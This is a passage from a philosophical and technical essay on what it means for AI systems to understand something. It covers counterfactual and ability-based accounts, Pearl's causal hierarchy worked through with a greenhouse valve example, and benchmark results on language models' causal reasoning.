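James Woodward made this kind of anticipation central in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. According to *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), he thinks that talk of "seeing" or "grasping" ultimately rests on the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?"

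The connected greenhouse explained that its tomatoes died because the soil stayed wet for nine days. To test whether it understands this, we could ask what would have happened if the watering had stopped after four days or the bed had drained faster. It should also know which changes would have made no difference, such as painting the door green. A system that can only repeat its explanation has recorded why the tomatoes died but does not understand it.

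The litmus paper is a problem for this account too. A child who has played with a chemistry set can correctly say that the paper would have stayed blue in water and turned red in vinegar, without knowing how acid changes the colour. Woodward could reply that she cannot say what would happen if the dye had a different structure, so her understanding is real but shallow. That seems a fair description of her, but it leaves open how many what-if questions someone must be able to answer, and which ones. A system could also answer any finite set of these questions using a prepared answer to each. A good account therefore has to specify what it takes to work the answer out, and causal models make that precise.

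### Hills's six abilities

In her 2016 article *Understanding Why*, Hills lists what a person must be able to do. Suppose that *q* is the reason why *p*. Someone who understands why *p* rightly believes this, and in suitable circumstances she can also:

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is probable;
4. conclude from *q′* that *p′*, or that *p′* is probable, where *p′* and *q′* are similar to *p* and *q* but not the same;
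5. give the right explanation, *q*, when she learns that *p*;
6. give the right explanation, *q′*, when she learns that *p′*.

Hills calls this *cognitive control*, because the person can manipulate the relation between the reason and what it explains. In the greenhouse, *p* might be that the tomatoes died and *q* that their soil stayed wet for nine days, while *p′* might be that the peppers died and *q′* that a blocked drain kept their soil wet for seven days. A student who has memorised the tomato story can manage the third and fifth items. The fourth and sixth are harder, because nobody has told her about the peppers.

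Some people who understand something would fail the second item, putting an explanation in new words. A mechanic may be able to repair any engine but be hopeless at explaining what she does, and Grimm allows that understanding can be inarticulate. A language model may well pass this item without understanding, since it is probably the easiest of the six for a system that has learned from so much text. Passing is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a mechanic.

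Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, raises a more general objection. She agrees that understanding involves abilities, but argues that they are the same kind we need for ordinary knowledge. For example, I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it been green, so even this simple knowledge requires an ability to keep track of changes. Sullivan may be right that understanding needs no special kind of ability. But Hills's fourth ability involves more than keeping track of one thing, such as a light. Someone who has it can apply a relation between two things to a new case, which many people who know why *p* cannot do.

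### Intelligible theories and correct explanations

De Regt's account is about scientists. He holds that they understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is *intelligible* to them, meaning that they have the skill to use it. In 2005 he and Dennis Dieks proposed a test for intelligibility, which scientists pass if they can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without an exact calculation.

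Their example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. The molecules push on the walls of a container by hitting them. If we heat the gas, the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. A physicist can see this without solving an equation.

As de Regt accepts, intelligibility depends on who is using the theory, so the test is hard to apply to machines. A computer that can solve the exact equations in a millisecond doesn't need the physicist's shortcut, and it isn't obvious that it understands gases any less as a result. Perhaps the test only describes how people compensate for calculating slowly. On the other hand, the physicist knows before she calculates that the speed of the molecules matters and the colour of the container does not. A program can solve the equations without being able to work that out.

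Michael Strevens puts less weight on skill and more on explanation. He holds that a person understands a phenomenon when she grasps a correct explanation of it. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei 2026) quotes his slogan, "No understanding without explanation". In Strevens's 2008 book *Depth*, an explanation is a deductive argument that mirrors a causal process and leaves out whatever makes no difference to the phenomenon. For example, the ideal gas law leaves out the forces that molecules exert on each other at a distance. We can set those forces to zero and still derive the fact that squeezing a gas raises its pressure.

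One advantage of this account is that whether an explanation is correct depends on facts about gases, not on how easy people find it to use. But Strevens still has to say what it is to *grasp* the explanation. If grasping is just knowing, the litmus paper is a counterexample, and if it is something more, most of the original problem remains. Peter Lipton also questioned whether understanding needs an explanation, since a person may learn how something works by handling it, before she has any explanation to grasp.

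### Compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed in 2019 that understanding is a form of compression. On his view, a person understands something better if she can recover more accurate and useful information about it from a smaller representation. Memorising a long list of facts is therefore a poor way to understand a subject, because the list is nearly as long as the information recovered from it.

The network that learned clock-style addition is a good example. Queloz and Beckmann recount how it began by memorising the sums in its training data. A researcher then left it training during a vacation and returned to find that it had become accurate on sums outside its training data, and that a compact circuit had replaced the memorised examples. A full table of sums for a 100-hour clock has 10,000 entries, but a procedure for adding angles needs only a position for each hour and a way to combine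 two of them.

However, compression can remove useful information. Wei discusses a forest fire that might have started from lightning, arson, a campfire or a fault in a power line. Combining the four explanations into "it was one of these" gives a short explanation that covers every case but does not identify what caused this fire. In Wei's logic, explanations have grades, and a combined explanation like this one gets a lower grade than any useful explanation that went into it.

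A compressed copy of an encyclopedia is a harder case for Wilkenfeld's account. The file is small and the whole encyclopedia can be recovered from it, but it understands nothing. Wilkenfeld can answer that the agent must be able to extract the information and use it. Chen and colleagues call his account a hybrid because it combines a claim about what the agent represents with a claim about what it can do.

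### Is understanding just more knowledge?

Some philosophers think none of this requires anything beyond knowledge. Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, argues that knowing is necessary and sufficient for understanding, so that a person understands why *p* if and only if she knows enough about why *p*. Kareem Khalifa identifies understanding with knowing a correct explanation. He agrees that understanding involves abilities, but calls them "especially unspecial" because scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another.

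This view handles a standard example well. A child learns from a reliable adult that a house burned down because of faulty wiring, while an electrician works this out from the ruins. Both know why the house burned down, but the electrician seems to understand it better. Sliwa can say that the electrician simply knows more, such as how a damaged cable heats up and what it can set alight.

*Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* objects that Sliwa's view leads to an infinite regress. The regress might begin when we tell the child how damaged cables heat up. She can learn that by rote too, along with whatever we tell her next. Sliwa could say that at some point the child knows enough, but would then have to say how much is enough without defining it as "enough to understand".

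Grimm and Pritchard take intermediate positions. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, because a person can be wrong about whether she has it and luck can prevent her from having it. But he thinks the mental act of grasping differs from the act often involved in knowing. Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, argues that understanding is not knowledge of causes, since each can occur without the other. He regards understanding as a cognitive achievement.

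For an artificial agent, the difficulty is whether being able to state a truth counts as knowing it. If storing a true sentence about wiring is enough for knowledge, then the hospital chart from the first section would also count as knowing a good deal of medicine. If the agent must be able to apply what it knows to the next fire, then Sliwa and Khalifa have included in knowledge much of what their opponents wanted to add to it. We would need to find out the same things about the agent on their view as on their opponents'. Machines also raise a problem that people do not, because philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs, as Chen and colleagues point out.

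### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues offer a way to state claims that a machine understands something, but they do not defend a theory of their own. Understanding is a relation between a system, *S*, and a target, *T*, so a claim should specify both. In the question "Do language models understand language?", the system might be language models in general, one trained model, a model that can search the internet, or a model and the person prompting it, considered as a unit. The target might be the meanings of words or only English syntax.

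A claim that a system understands a domain should also specify the kind of understanding. On *model-based* accounts, understanding consists in what is inside the system, such as a representation of the domain, while on *ability-based* accounts it consists in what the system can do. Someone might also add a requirement about the system's history or about conscious experience.

Two imaginary programs show why this matters. Each takes a number of seconds and returns how far an object falls in that time. The first, LOOK-UP, has a table of observed distances. The second, EQUATION, uses a formula from Newtonian physics:

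$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

Here *d* is the distance, *t* is the time, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, the formula gives 19.6 metres. It leaves out air resistance, so it can be less accurate than a table of real observations. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on these scores. Dr Benchmark ranks LOOK-UP higher because she thinks test performance at least partly *constitutes* understanding. Dr Decode thinks performance is only *evidence* of understanding, and he prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time, which LOOK-UP does at best implicitly. More test results of the same kind would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how performance relates to understanding.

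An ability-based account can still favour EQUATION over LOOK-UP. If the table has no entry for 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP can't say how far an object falls in that time, while EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres. Suppose the original test had 100 questions and we add 100 more about times missing from the table. LOOK-UP's score drops to 41.5 per cent, while EQUATION's stays at 76 per cent if air resistance spoils the new answers as often as the old ones. Someone who thinks that understanding is the ability to handle new cases will now agree with Dr Decode about which program understands more. They will still disagree about why, because Dr Decode treats the new scores only as better evidence of what is inside the program.

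A system's history can also matter. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it directly to actual falling objects, including the effects of air resistance. Chen and colleagues suggest that we might then credit it with understanding a narrow target, though hardly gravity. In another of their examples, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex. It has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. If we think the therapist understands only the first Alex, the reason must be its history. This seems right if the question is whom its knowledge is *about*. It is less clear that history affects how well the therapist understands, since its advice would suit both patients equally.

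The distinction between understanding and evidence for it also affects how we interpret exams. A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because people who score well usually have relevant knowledge, experience and other abilities. A language model may have reached the same score without them, so we would need a separate reason to think the connection holds for models before drawing the same conclusion.

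### A definition for artificial agents

Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues proposed a definition for engineers in their 2016 paper *About Understanding*. They treat a phenomenon as a set of elements, together with the relations that connect these elements to one another and to other things. An agent has a set of models of the phenomenon. It understands the phenomenon better the more of the elements and relations its models cover, and the more accurate the models are. To find out how well an agent understands something, we test whether it can:

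- predict the phenomenon;
- achieve goals that involve it;
- explain it;
- re-create it.

In the greenhouse, the agent would have to forecast Friday's soil moisture, keep it within a range the grower chooses, and explain why a bed failed. For the last test, it might build a simulation in which beds fail for the same reasons.

This account is more demanding than most of the philosophical ones, and easier to apply. Requiring all four tests also excludes some systems that could pass one without understanding. A system can forecast moisture from a correlation with the day of the week, but the correlation won't help it when the grower asks for drier soil. A system can also recite an explanation from a manual without being able to simulate anything. But the tests measure only what the agent does, although the definition is about its models. An agent could pass all four with a different method for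 each, and might not use its best model of the soil in any of them.

### Idle models and unconnected abilities

The philosophical accounts face the same difficulty. If understanding consists in having a model, the model may go unused. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. We would hesitate to say that she understands the law, however accurate the encoding. Similarly, we could install a perfect causal model of root rot in the display-only greenhouse without connecting it to anything. The greenhouse would still water its seedlings by the timer, even though it contained an excellent account of why they were dying.

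If understanding consists in abilities, we have to say what makes them a single thing. Hills lists six and Thórisson and colleagues list four, and a program could in principle have a separate look-up table for each. Ned Block imagined a machine that works entirely by look-up. We don't normally worry about this with a person. If a student can explain why a bridge collapsed, we expect her to be able to predict whether a similar bridge will hold. If she can't explain the collapse, we doubt that she understood it.

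Queloz and Beckmann argue that these expectations rest on an assumption they call *monophonic*, that one mechanism underlies all the abilities that understanding gives a person. The assumption works well enough for people, even if the brain is more divided than it implies. But a language model's answer may come from many mechanisms of uneven quality, so a good explanation is weaker evidence that the model will also predict well. They think we need a conception of understanding that does not require a single mechanism, and they do not conclude that language models cannot understand.

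One option is to require that the agent have both a model and the abilities, and that it use the model when it exercises them. *Explanation, understanding, and control* (Smith, 2014) proposes something close to this. To understand why something happened, an agent must represent a successful explanation of it and be able to use that representation to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions. The display-only greenhouse fails because it doesn't use its model in any of its decisions, and a set of separate tables fails because it contains no explanation to use.

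An engineer could also test for Smith's condition by changing what the connected greenhouse has stored about how long roots survive in wet soil. If its forecasts, incident reports and watering schedule all change to match, they depend on the same information. If only the reports change, the watering schedule must depend on something else.

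## What is counterfactual use of knowledge, and how can an agent have a causal model without using it?

Even if the engineer finds that the greenhouse's watering schedule depends on stored information about the soil, it could still be the wrong information for the job. To decide whether to shut a valve, an agent needs to know what shutting it would do, and a record of what usually happens when the valve is shut may not show that. Woodward's what-if questions depend on this distinction, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made precise.

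### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives examples of each. "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" is a question about *association*, which we answer from what we observe. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is about an *intervention*, in which someone sets a variable from outside. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a *counterfactual* question, because it is about what would have happened without the aspirin in a case that has already occurred.

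An agent can answer all three with a *structural causal model*. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a set of equations, one for each variable, and a probability for each combination of background facts outside the model. Each equation gives a variable's value from its direct causes and the background facts.

Take a greenhouse whose roof is open in summer, so that rain reaches the soil. It rains on half of all days. An old controller opens the valve on 90 per cent of dry days and, by mistake, on 10 per cent of rainy ones. The soil is wet if the valve is open or it rains. Write *R* for rain, *V* for an open valve and *S* for wet soil, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no:

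$$R = U_R \qquad V = \begin{cases} 1-R & \text{if } U_V = 0\\ R & \text{if } U_V = 1 \end{cases} \qquad S = \max(R, V)$$

The background facts are the weather, *U_R*, which is 1 with probability 0.5, and a slip by the controller, *U_V*, which is 1 with probability 0.1. Over 100 typical days, the equations give:

| | Valve open | Valve shut |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 45 | 5 |
| Rainy day | 5 | 45 |

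If the agent *sees* that the valve is shut, it should expect wet soil with probability 0.9, because 45 of the 50 days with a shut valve are rainy.

If the agent *shuts* the valve itself, whatever the weather, it overrides the controller. We therefore replace the equation for *V* with *V* = 0 and leave the others alone. It still rains on half of all days, so the probability of wet soil is only 0.5. A shut valve used to be a sign of rain, but it isn't one when the agent is doing the shutting. Pearl's notation keeps the two apart:

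$$P(S=1 \mid V=0) = 0.9 \qquad P(S=1 \mid do(V=0)) = 0.5$$

Now suppose that yesterday the valve was open and the soil was wet. Would the soil have been wet if the valve had been shut? The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background facts from what happened (*abduction*). It rained on 5 of the 50 days with an open valve, so the probability that it rained yesterday is 0.1.
2. Set the valve to shut and keep those background facts.
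3. Recompute the soil. It would have been wet only if it rained, so the answer is 0.1.

The first step is easy to leave out, but without it the agent would simulate a new day with the valve shut and get 0.5. That answer is wrong because the question is about yesterday, which was probably dry. *World Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about learned simulators: the real and imagined courses of events must share the same inferred background and differ only in the action.

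Observation alone doesn't generally settle what an intervention would do. If the greenhouse's log recorded the valve and the soil but not the rain, a different greenhouse could produce the same log, one where a coin toss sets the valve and the soil stays wet on 90 per cent of days without any watering. Shutting the valve there would leave the soil wet on 90 per cent of days, compared with 50 per cent in the first greenhouse. The causal hierarchy theorem generalises this by showing that observational data cannot determine the answers to causal questions without some causal assumptions.

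### The right equations in the wrong place

Suppose one component of an agent stores the equations above, but the planner reads only the 0.9. The grower asks the agent to save water. Because the soil is wet on nine out of ten days when the valve is shut, the planner shuts it for the summer. Half the days then end with dry soil, compared with five in a hundred under the old controller.

The agent's equations are correct, and 0.9 is the right answer to a question about association. The agent fails because it uses that answer to decide on an intervention, although it already has what it needs to work out the 0.5. It has a component with counterfactual content but does not use that content counterfactually. To do so, it would have to set the valve in its model to the value it is considering, recompute, and base its decision on the result.

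Asking the agent questions might not reveal the problem. If the module that answers the grower's questions can read the equations, it will correctly answer that shutting the valve leaves the soil wet on half of all days, while the planner keeps shutting the valve.

Flexible use would require the same equations to serve at least four purposes:

- *Prediction*. When the agent finds the valve shut, it expects wet soil with probability 0.9.
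- *Planning*. It works out that shutting the valve itself would lower this to 0.5, and leaves the valve open on dry days.
- *Diagnosis*. When the soil was dry on Tuesday, it infers that there was no rain and the valve was shut, and that opening the valve would have prevented the failure.
- *A new goal*. Training rewarded the agent for wet soil, but the grower now wants a dry week to lift her bulbs. The agent works out that it must close the roof as well as the valve.

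The engineer can check for separately stored answers as before, by changing what the agent has stored. If the climate changes so that it rains on only one day in five, and the engineer updates only that number in the equations, the answers to the three questions should change from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to about 0.69, 0.2 and 0.03. A planner that stores its own 0.5 would keep using 0.5 instead of 0.2.

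We can also ask Pearl's questions about the agent itself. A probe that reads the equations from its activations establishes only an association. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes methods such as deleting a component, or replacing its activations with those from another input, as interventions. (Whether every sufficiently competent agent must contain a causal model is a separate question, and there are theorems about it.)

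Some engineers design agents for this kind of reuse. Oh explains that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and what it learns is tied to one task. If the agent instead learns how its environment responds to actions, it can keep that model when its goal changes. But even programs that plan with explicitly written models are seldom very flexible. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, surveyed programs that can reconsider the available actions, the starting state or the goal. For example, when a delivery truck runs low on fuel, a program might change the goal from delivering two packages to delivering one. They found very few programs that can reconsider more than one of these.

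### The causal parrots dispute

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether language models could get beyond association. Zečević and colleagues argued that the models "cannot be causal". The causal hierarchy theorem seems to rule it out for a system trained only on observations, however large the system is, but they noticed that the observations may include text about causes. A model can learn that it gets colder as you climb a mountain without seeing any temperature readings, because people have written this down. Zečević and colleagues conjectured that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and the answer correlates with the question, in which case it is reciting causal knowledge like a parrot.

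Suppose the greenhouse's manual says that shutting the valve leaves the soil wet on half of all days. A planner trained on the manual could learn the figure of 0.5 and avoid its mistake. But it would still use 0.5 in a drier summer, when the right figure is 0.2. The objection is therefore serious, because a recited fact about an intervention works only while the underlying conditions stay the same.

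Their experiments were less decisive. They asked models twenty questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45 per cent right, and two other models got 50 and 20 per cent. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 75 per cent. But GPT-4 got all of them right, and so did GPT-3 after seeing a few worked examples. Zečević and colleagues replied that GPT-4 may have trained on their questions, which were already public, and that GPT-3 may have been copying the reasoning in the examples. Both are possible, but a model that can apply a copied form of reasoning to new variables is doing more than reciting facts.

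In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already answered an earlier version of the argument. They agreed that passive data is limited, but argued that a system can use it to learn how to experiment, and then discover new causes by experimenting. They compared this to someone who learns to be a scientist by reading about past experiments.

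To test this, they trained an agent to imitate an expert in a world with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected. It was then given a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best intervention. D never affected E in the training data, even indirectly, but was the main influence on E in the test. The agent still got close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler strategies, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had worked best so far. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on those marked as relevant, even when it had never seen that combination of relevant variables.

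Lampinen and colleagues also showed that Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could generalise strategies of this kind from a few examples with explanations.

The agent could not have recited that D affects E, because nothing in its training data had shown this. The result refutes the claim that passive training can only produce systems that recite their training data, provided the system can intervene once it is in use. It doesn't show that ordinary text teaches good experimental strategies, since the agent's training data came from an ideal expert. Training data can also teach bad habits. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes models trained on the results of interventions that always had positive effects. When the models later received evidence about systems with negative effects, they still predicted a positive effect 96.3 per cent of the time.

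### Can language models answer what-if questions?

Many tests of "counterfactual" reasoning leave out abduction. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that if a question supplies all the background facts, a model can answer it by changing one value and calculating forwards. This requires only reasoning about an intervention.

They therefore wrote questions about short computer programs containing a hidden number, *r*. In one program, *r* is between 2 and 8. If the input *x* is 15 or less, the program returns *r* − *x*. If *x* is greater than 15, it returns *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5 and *r* times *x* otherwise. The researchers tell the model that the program returned −4 for an input of 10, and ask what it would have returned for an input of 20. The model has to work out that *r* was 6 and then multiply 6 by 20 to get 120. In the easier version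 of each question, the researchers reveal *r*.

Hiding *r* lowered the accuracy of strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, by 25 to 40 per cent. On programs with three hidden numbers, o4-mini found the full set of possible answers only 42.3 per cent of the time. The models could run the programs, so their errors came mostly from failing to infer the background facts. Some assumed an arbitrary value for *r* when the problem became complicated.

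How a model learns this skill affects how widely it can use it. Vashishtha and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Its score rose from 13.9 to 59 per cent on the kind of program it had practised, but fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per cent on programs with loops. When they instead rewarded the same model for correct answers, it reached 67.8 per cent on the practised kind. The skill also transferred to programs with loops, where the score rose to a still poor 8.1 per cent, and to word problems in ordinary English.

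Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can in principle perform abduction. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) showed in *Counterfactual reasoning* that small transformers can infer the hidden noise in a simple numerical task and reuse it to predict what would have happened with a different input.

High scores on what-if questions are harder to interpret. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined CLadder, a program that generates yes/no questions on all three of Pearl's levels. On 9,866 new questions, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7 per cent when allowed to reason before answering. But a random forest, a simple statistical method, scored 87 per cent after training on features such as the first two probabilities in the question and whether it contained the word "increase". Removing the description of the causal structure lowered the scores of five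 leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With the necessary probabilities removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned superficial patterns from CLadder data in their training sets. They are right that the overall score proves little, but one of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. On counterfactual questions about systems with no element of chance, the random forest scored 48.6 per cent, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94 per cent. Either GPT-5.5 found a pattern that the random forest's features missed, or it was working the answers out.

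They also report that leading models scored about 50 per cent on another set of questions, CounterBench. This is weak evidence against the models, because they had to answer in one word and because the random forest scored 79.1 per cent, which suggests that CounterBench has superficial patterns of its own.

Familiar words help some models too. *Caliper* (2026) replaced meaningful variable names in CLadder questions with anonymous ones. The average score of five small open models fell from 61.8 to 54.2 per cent on questions about interventions, but only from 56 to 53.4 per cent on counterfactual ones. The counterfactual scores were already close to the level of guessing and had little room to fall, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the models' counterfactual reasoning was more robust.

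### Changing the rules of a familiar task

If a model works out its answers from the rules of a task, changing the rules should change its answers. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested this with mathematics. One problem changed the order of operations so that addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. The model still used the order it had learned. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8 per cent on ordinary problems and 41.2 per cent on a set of problems with changed rules. A smaller model's score fell from 64.2 to 36 per cent.

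Larger models make similar mistakes. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) gave eleven models well-known logic puzzles and altered versions of them. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered ones, often because they gave the solution to the original puzzle. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions where the usual advice is wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Models averaged 40 per cent on these questions. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to models failing to activate knowledge they have, since they "know" that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there. If so, the models resemble the greenhouse whose planner never reads the equations.

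One alternative explanation is that altered tasks are simply harder. *Absurd World* (2026) proposes ruling this out by changing the rules of everyday tasks while keeping their complexity the same.

Other evidence suggests that models do more than remember. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes disguised versions of games such as tic-tac-toe, with different wording but the same possible moves and outcomes. The models played the disguised games about as well as the originals. They often recognised the game from its rules and could then have used remembered strategies, but they recognised the more heavily disguised games much less often.

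These results are compatible. The models did better on the disguised games, which changed the surface of a task but kept its structure, than on the mathematics problems and puzzles, which changed the structure but kept the surface. An agent that uses a causal model well should play a disguised game the same way as the original and change its answer when the structure of a problem or puzzle changes.

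An agent may not be told when a rule has changed. In text puzzles described in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a key normally opens a chest but sometimes fails, either because it jammed or because the lock has changed. Suppose one lock in ten has changed, and the key jams half the time in an unchanged lock. After one failure, the probability that the lock has changed is 18 per cent, so it makes sense to try again. After four failures it is 64 per cent, and the agent should try another tool. This is abduction used for planning, since the agent infers from the failures whether the lock has changed in order to decide what to do next.

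### Diagnosing and repairing a system

Models also seem better at recognising causes than at predicting the effects of acting on them. When *CCRV-Bench* (2026) added constraints to causal questions about pictures, the scores of 14 models fell by 12.7 points for identifying a causal relation and by 22.3 points for predicting the outcome of an intervention.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents can use causal knowledge to act. The researchers built simulated production systems, including greenhouses, in which output has dropped for a hidden reason. An agent has 15 experiments to find a repair, and can take measurements or change any of about 25 controls. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random so that general knowledge would not reveal the answer. To succeed, the agent must recommend a repair that recovers at least 90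 per cent of the best possible improvement and give a largely correct causal explanation.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent, averaged over three runs. The researchers also gave the models a separate set of causal questions and decisions, where the task specified what to find out. The table compares, in per cent, each model's best score on that set with its progress in its first run of the repair task.

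| Model | Posed questions | Tested a relevant control by itself | Tried a working repair | Repaired and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77 | 94 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77 | 91 | 44 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 59 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 57 | 6 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer causal questions that someone else had posed, but it almost never repaired anything. The GPT-6 models did worse on the questions and much better on the repairs. The format may explain some of this difference, because GPT-6 Astra's score on the questions ranged from 41 to 77 per cent depending on the software around it. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a model can intervene well because it answers questions about interventions well.

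Some failures came more from losing track of evidence than from poor causal reasoning. By default, an agent saw only its latest result and its own notes, although it could run code on the stored data. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its success rate rose from 41 to 56 per cent.

A successful repair is not good evidence of a causal model either. Agents that tried a working repair nearly always recommended it, but only 55 per cent of the working repairs came with a correct explanation. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them found a working repair in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but it explained the causes poorly. When two independent causes had each lowered output and a repair required two changes, the program failed, and GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in only 6 per cent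 of cases.

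## Is an accurate internal model of the domain enough?

The planner in the last section ignored a correct set of equations because we designed it that way. A trained neural network is less likely to contain a model it doesn't use. Training adjusts the weights to improve the output, so a model of the domain will usually develop only if it affects the output. Someone could therefore accept the greenhouse example and still hold that a trained network understands a domain whenever it contains an accurate model of it.

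### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz make a case of this kind for language models. They start from the idea, which they share with Kvanvig and Grimm, that understanding is a matter of seeing connections, and they look for connections inside the network. They distinguish three tiers:

- *Conceptual understanding* requires a feature that connects the many appearances of one thing. For example, researchers found a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face and to lines of code that draw eyes.
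- *State-of-the-world understanding* requires connections between features. A connection between the features for Michael Jordan and basketball lets the model represent the fact that he plays it. The model must also keep track of changes in the world.
- *Principled understanding* requires a compact circuit that can produce many facts the model would otherwise have to memorise.

The network that learned clock-style addition belongs to the third tier. Neighbouring positions on one circle are hard to tell apart, so the network uses several circles that turn at different speeds and picks the answer that fits all of them.

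Queloz and Beckmann describe the same method in the shared addition circuit of Llama-3.1-8B. To find which month comes eight months after June, the model computes 8 + 6. On a circle with five positions, 14 shares a position with 4, 9 and 19, but a circle with twenty positions separates them. A later step converts 14 into February. Because the model uses this circuit for very different questions, the circuit arguably embodies a general principle of addition.

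Beckmann and Queloz think that simpler mechanisms, such as memorised phrases and rules of thumb, remain alongside circuits like this in the same network. A model can therefore have principled understanding of one task and none of another.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a more general definition, intended for both people and machines. An agent has *systematic understanding* of a property of a target if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, stable "bridge principles" link the model to the target, and the model supports reliable prediction. He borrows Dennett's test for real regularities, which requires a description that is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance.

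The bridge principles are easy to overlook. Suppose a greenhouse program has an excellent model of how soil dries, and one of its variables stands for the moisture in bed 3. If someone swaps the sensors in beds 3 and 4, that variable will track bed 4. The model of drying is as good as before, but the program's predictions about bed 3 will be wrong.

Freeborn thinks that present-day networks often meet his conditions, but that their understanding is *fractured*. A typical network fits a curve to its data by joining very many flat pieces. The result can track real patterns, but the network's internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the domain. Its competence also tends to consist of fragments that each work locally but aren't unified by a small set of principles. This would explain why the same system can do some hard tasks well and fail at easy ones.

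Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured" because it suggests that the network has lost an earlier unity. They argue that having many parallel mechanisms can make a network more accurate and robust. The dispute is partly about words, since both sides accept that the network has many mechanisms and that they are uneven.

Freeborn does not claim that his conditions are enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding, such as a grasp of causal mechanisms. He also leaves language models for separate treatment, where he thinks we should first ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world.

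### What a robust agent must have learned

This question matters largely because capable agents can't always do without internal models. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that one kind of competence requires a causal model.

They consider an agent that makes a single decision and receives a score, which depends on the decision and on variables in its environment. The proof makes three main assumptions:

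- The decision doesn't change the variables that affect the score. A doctor who sorts patients by risk is an example, because the sorting itself doesn't make anyone better or worse.
- The best decision depends on how likely the variables are to take each value, so that the agent can't always do the same thing.
- The agent decides well after any of a large set of changes to its environment. Someone might fix a variable at some value, remap its values, or choose at random between several such changes. The agent learns what the change is but gets no practice under the new conditions.

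If the agent makes the best possible decision after every such change, we can work out the true causal model from its decisions alone. This model covers every variable that influences the score, including ones the agent never observes. The only exceptions are environments with very finely tuned probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, we get an approximate model that may leave out weak causal links.

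The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a program has to report whether the soil in the greenhouse is wet, without seeing it, and scores a point if it is right. An engineer tells the program that she will soak the soil with probability *q*, and will otherwise shut the valve and leave the soil alone. Let *x* be the probability of wet soil when she shuts the valve. The soil is then wet with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*x*, and a good program will switch from "dry" to "wet" when this passes one half. If it switches at *q* = 0.375, then

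$$0.375 + 0.625x = 0.5, \qquad x = 0.2$$

This is the figure for a shut valve in the drier summer described in the last section. We have found the effect of an intervention without looking inside the program or asking it about valves. We can get the rest of the model by asking similar questions about other mixtures.

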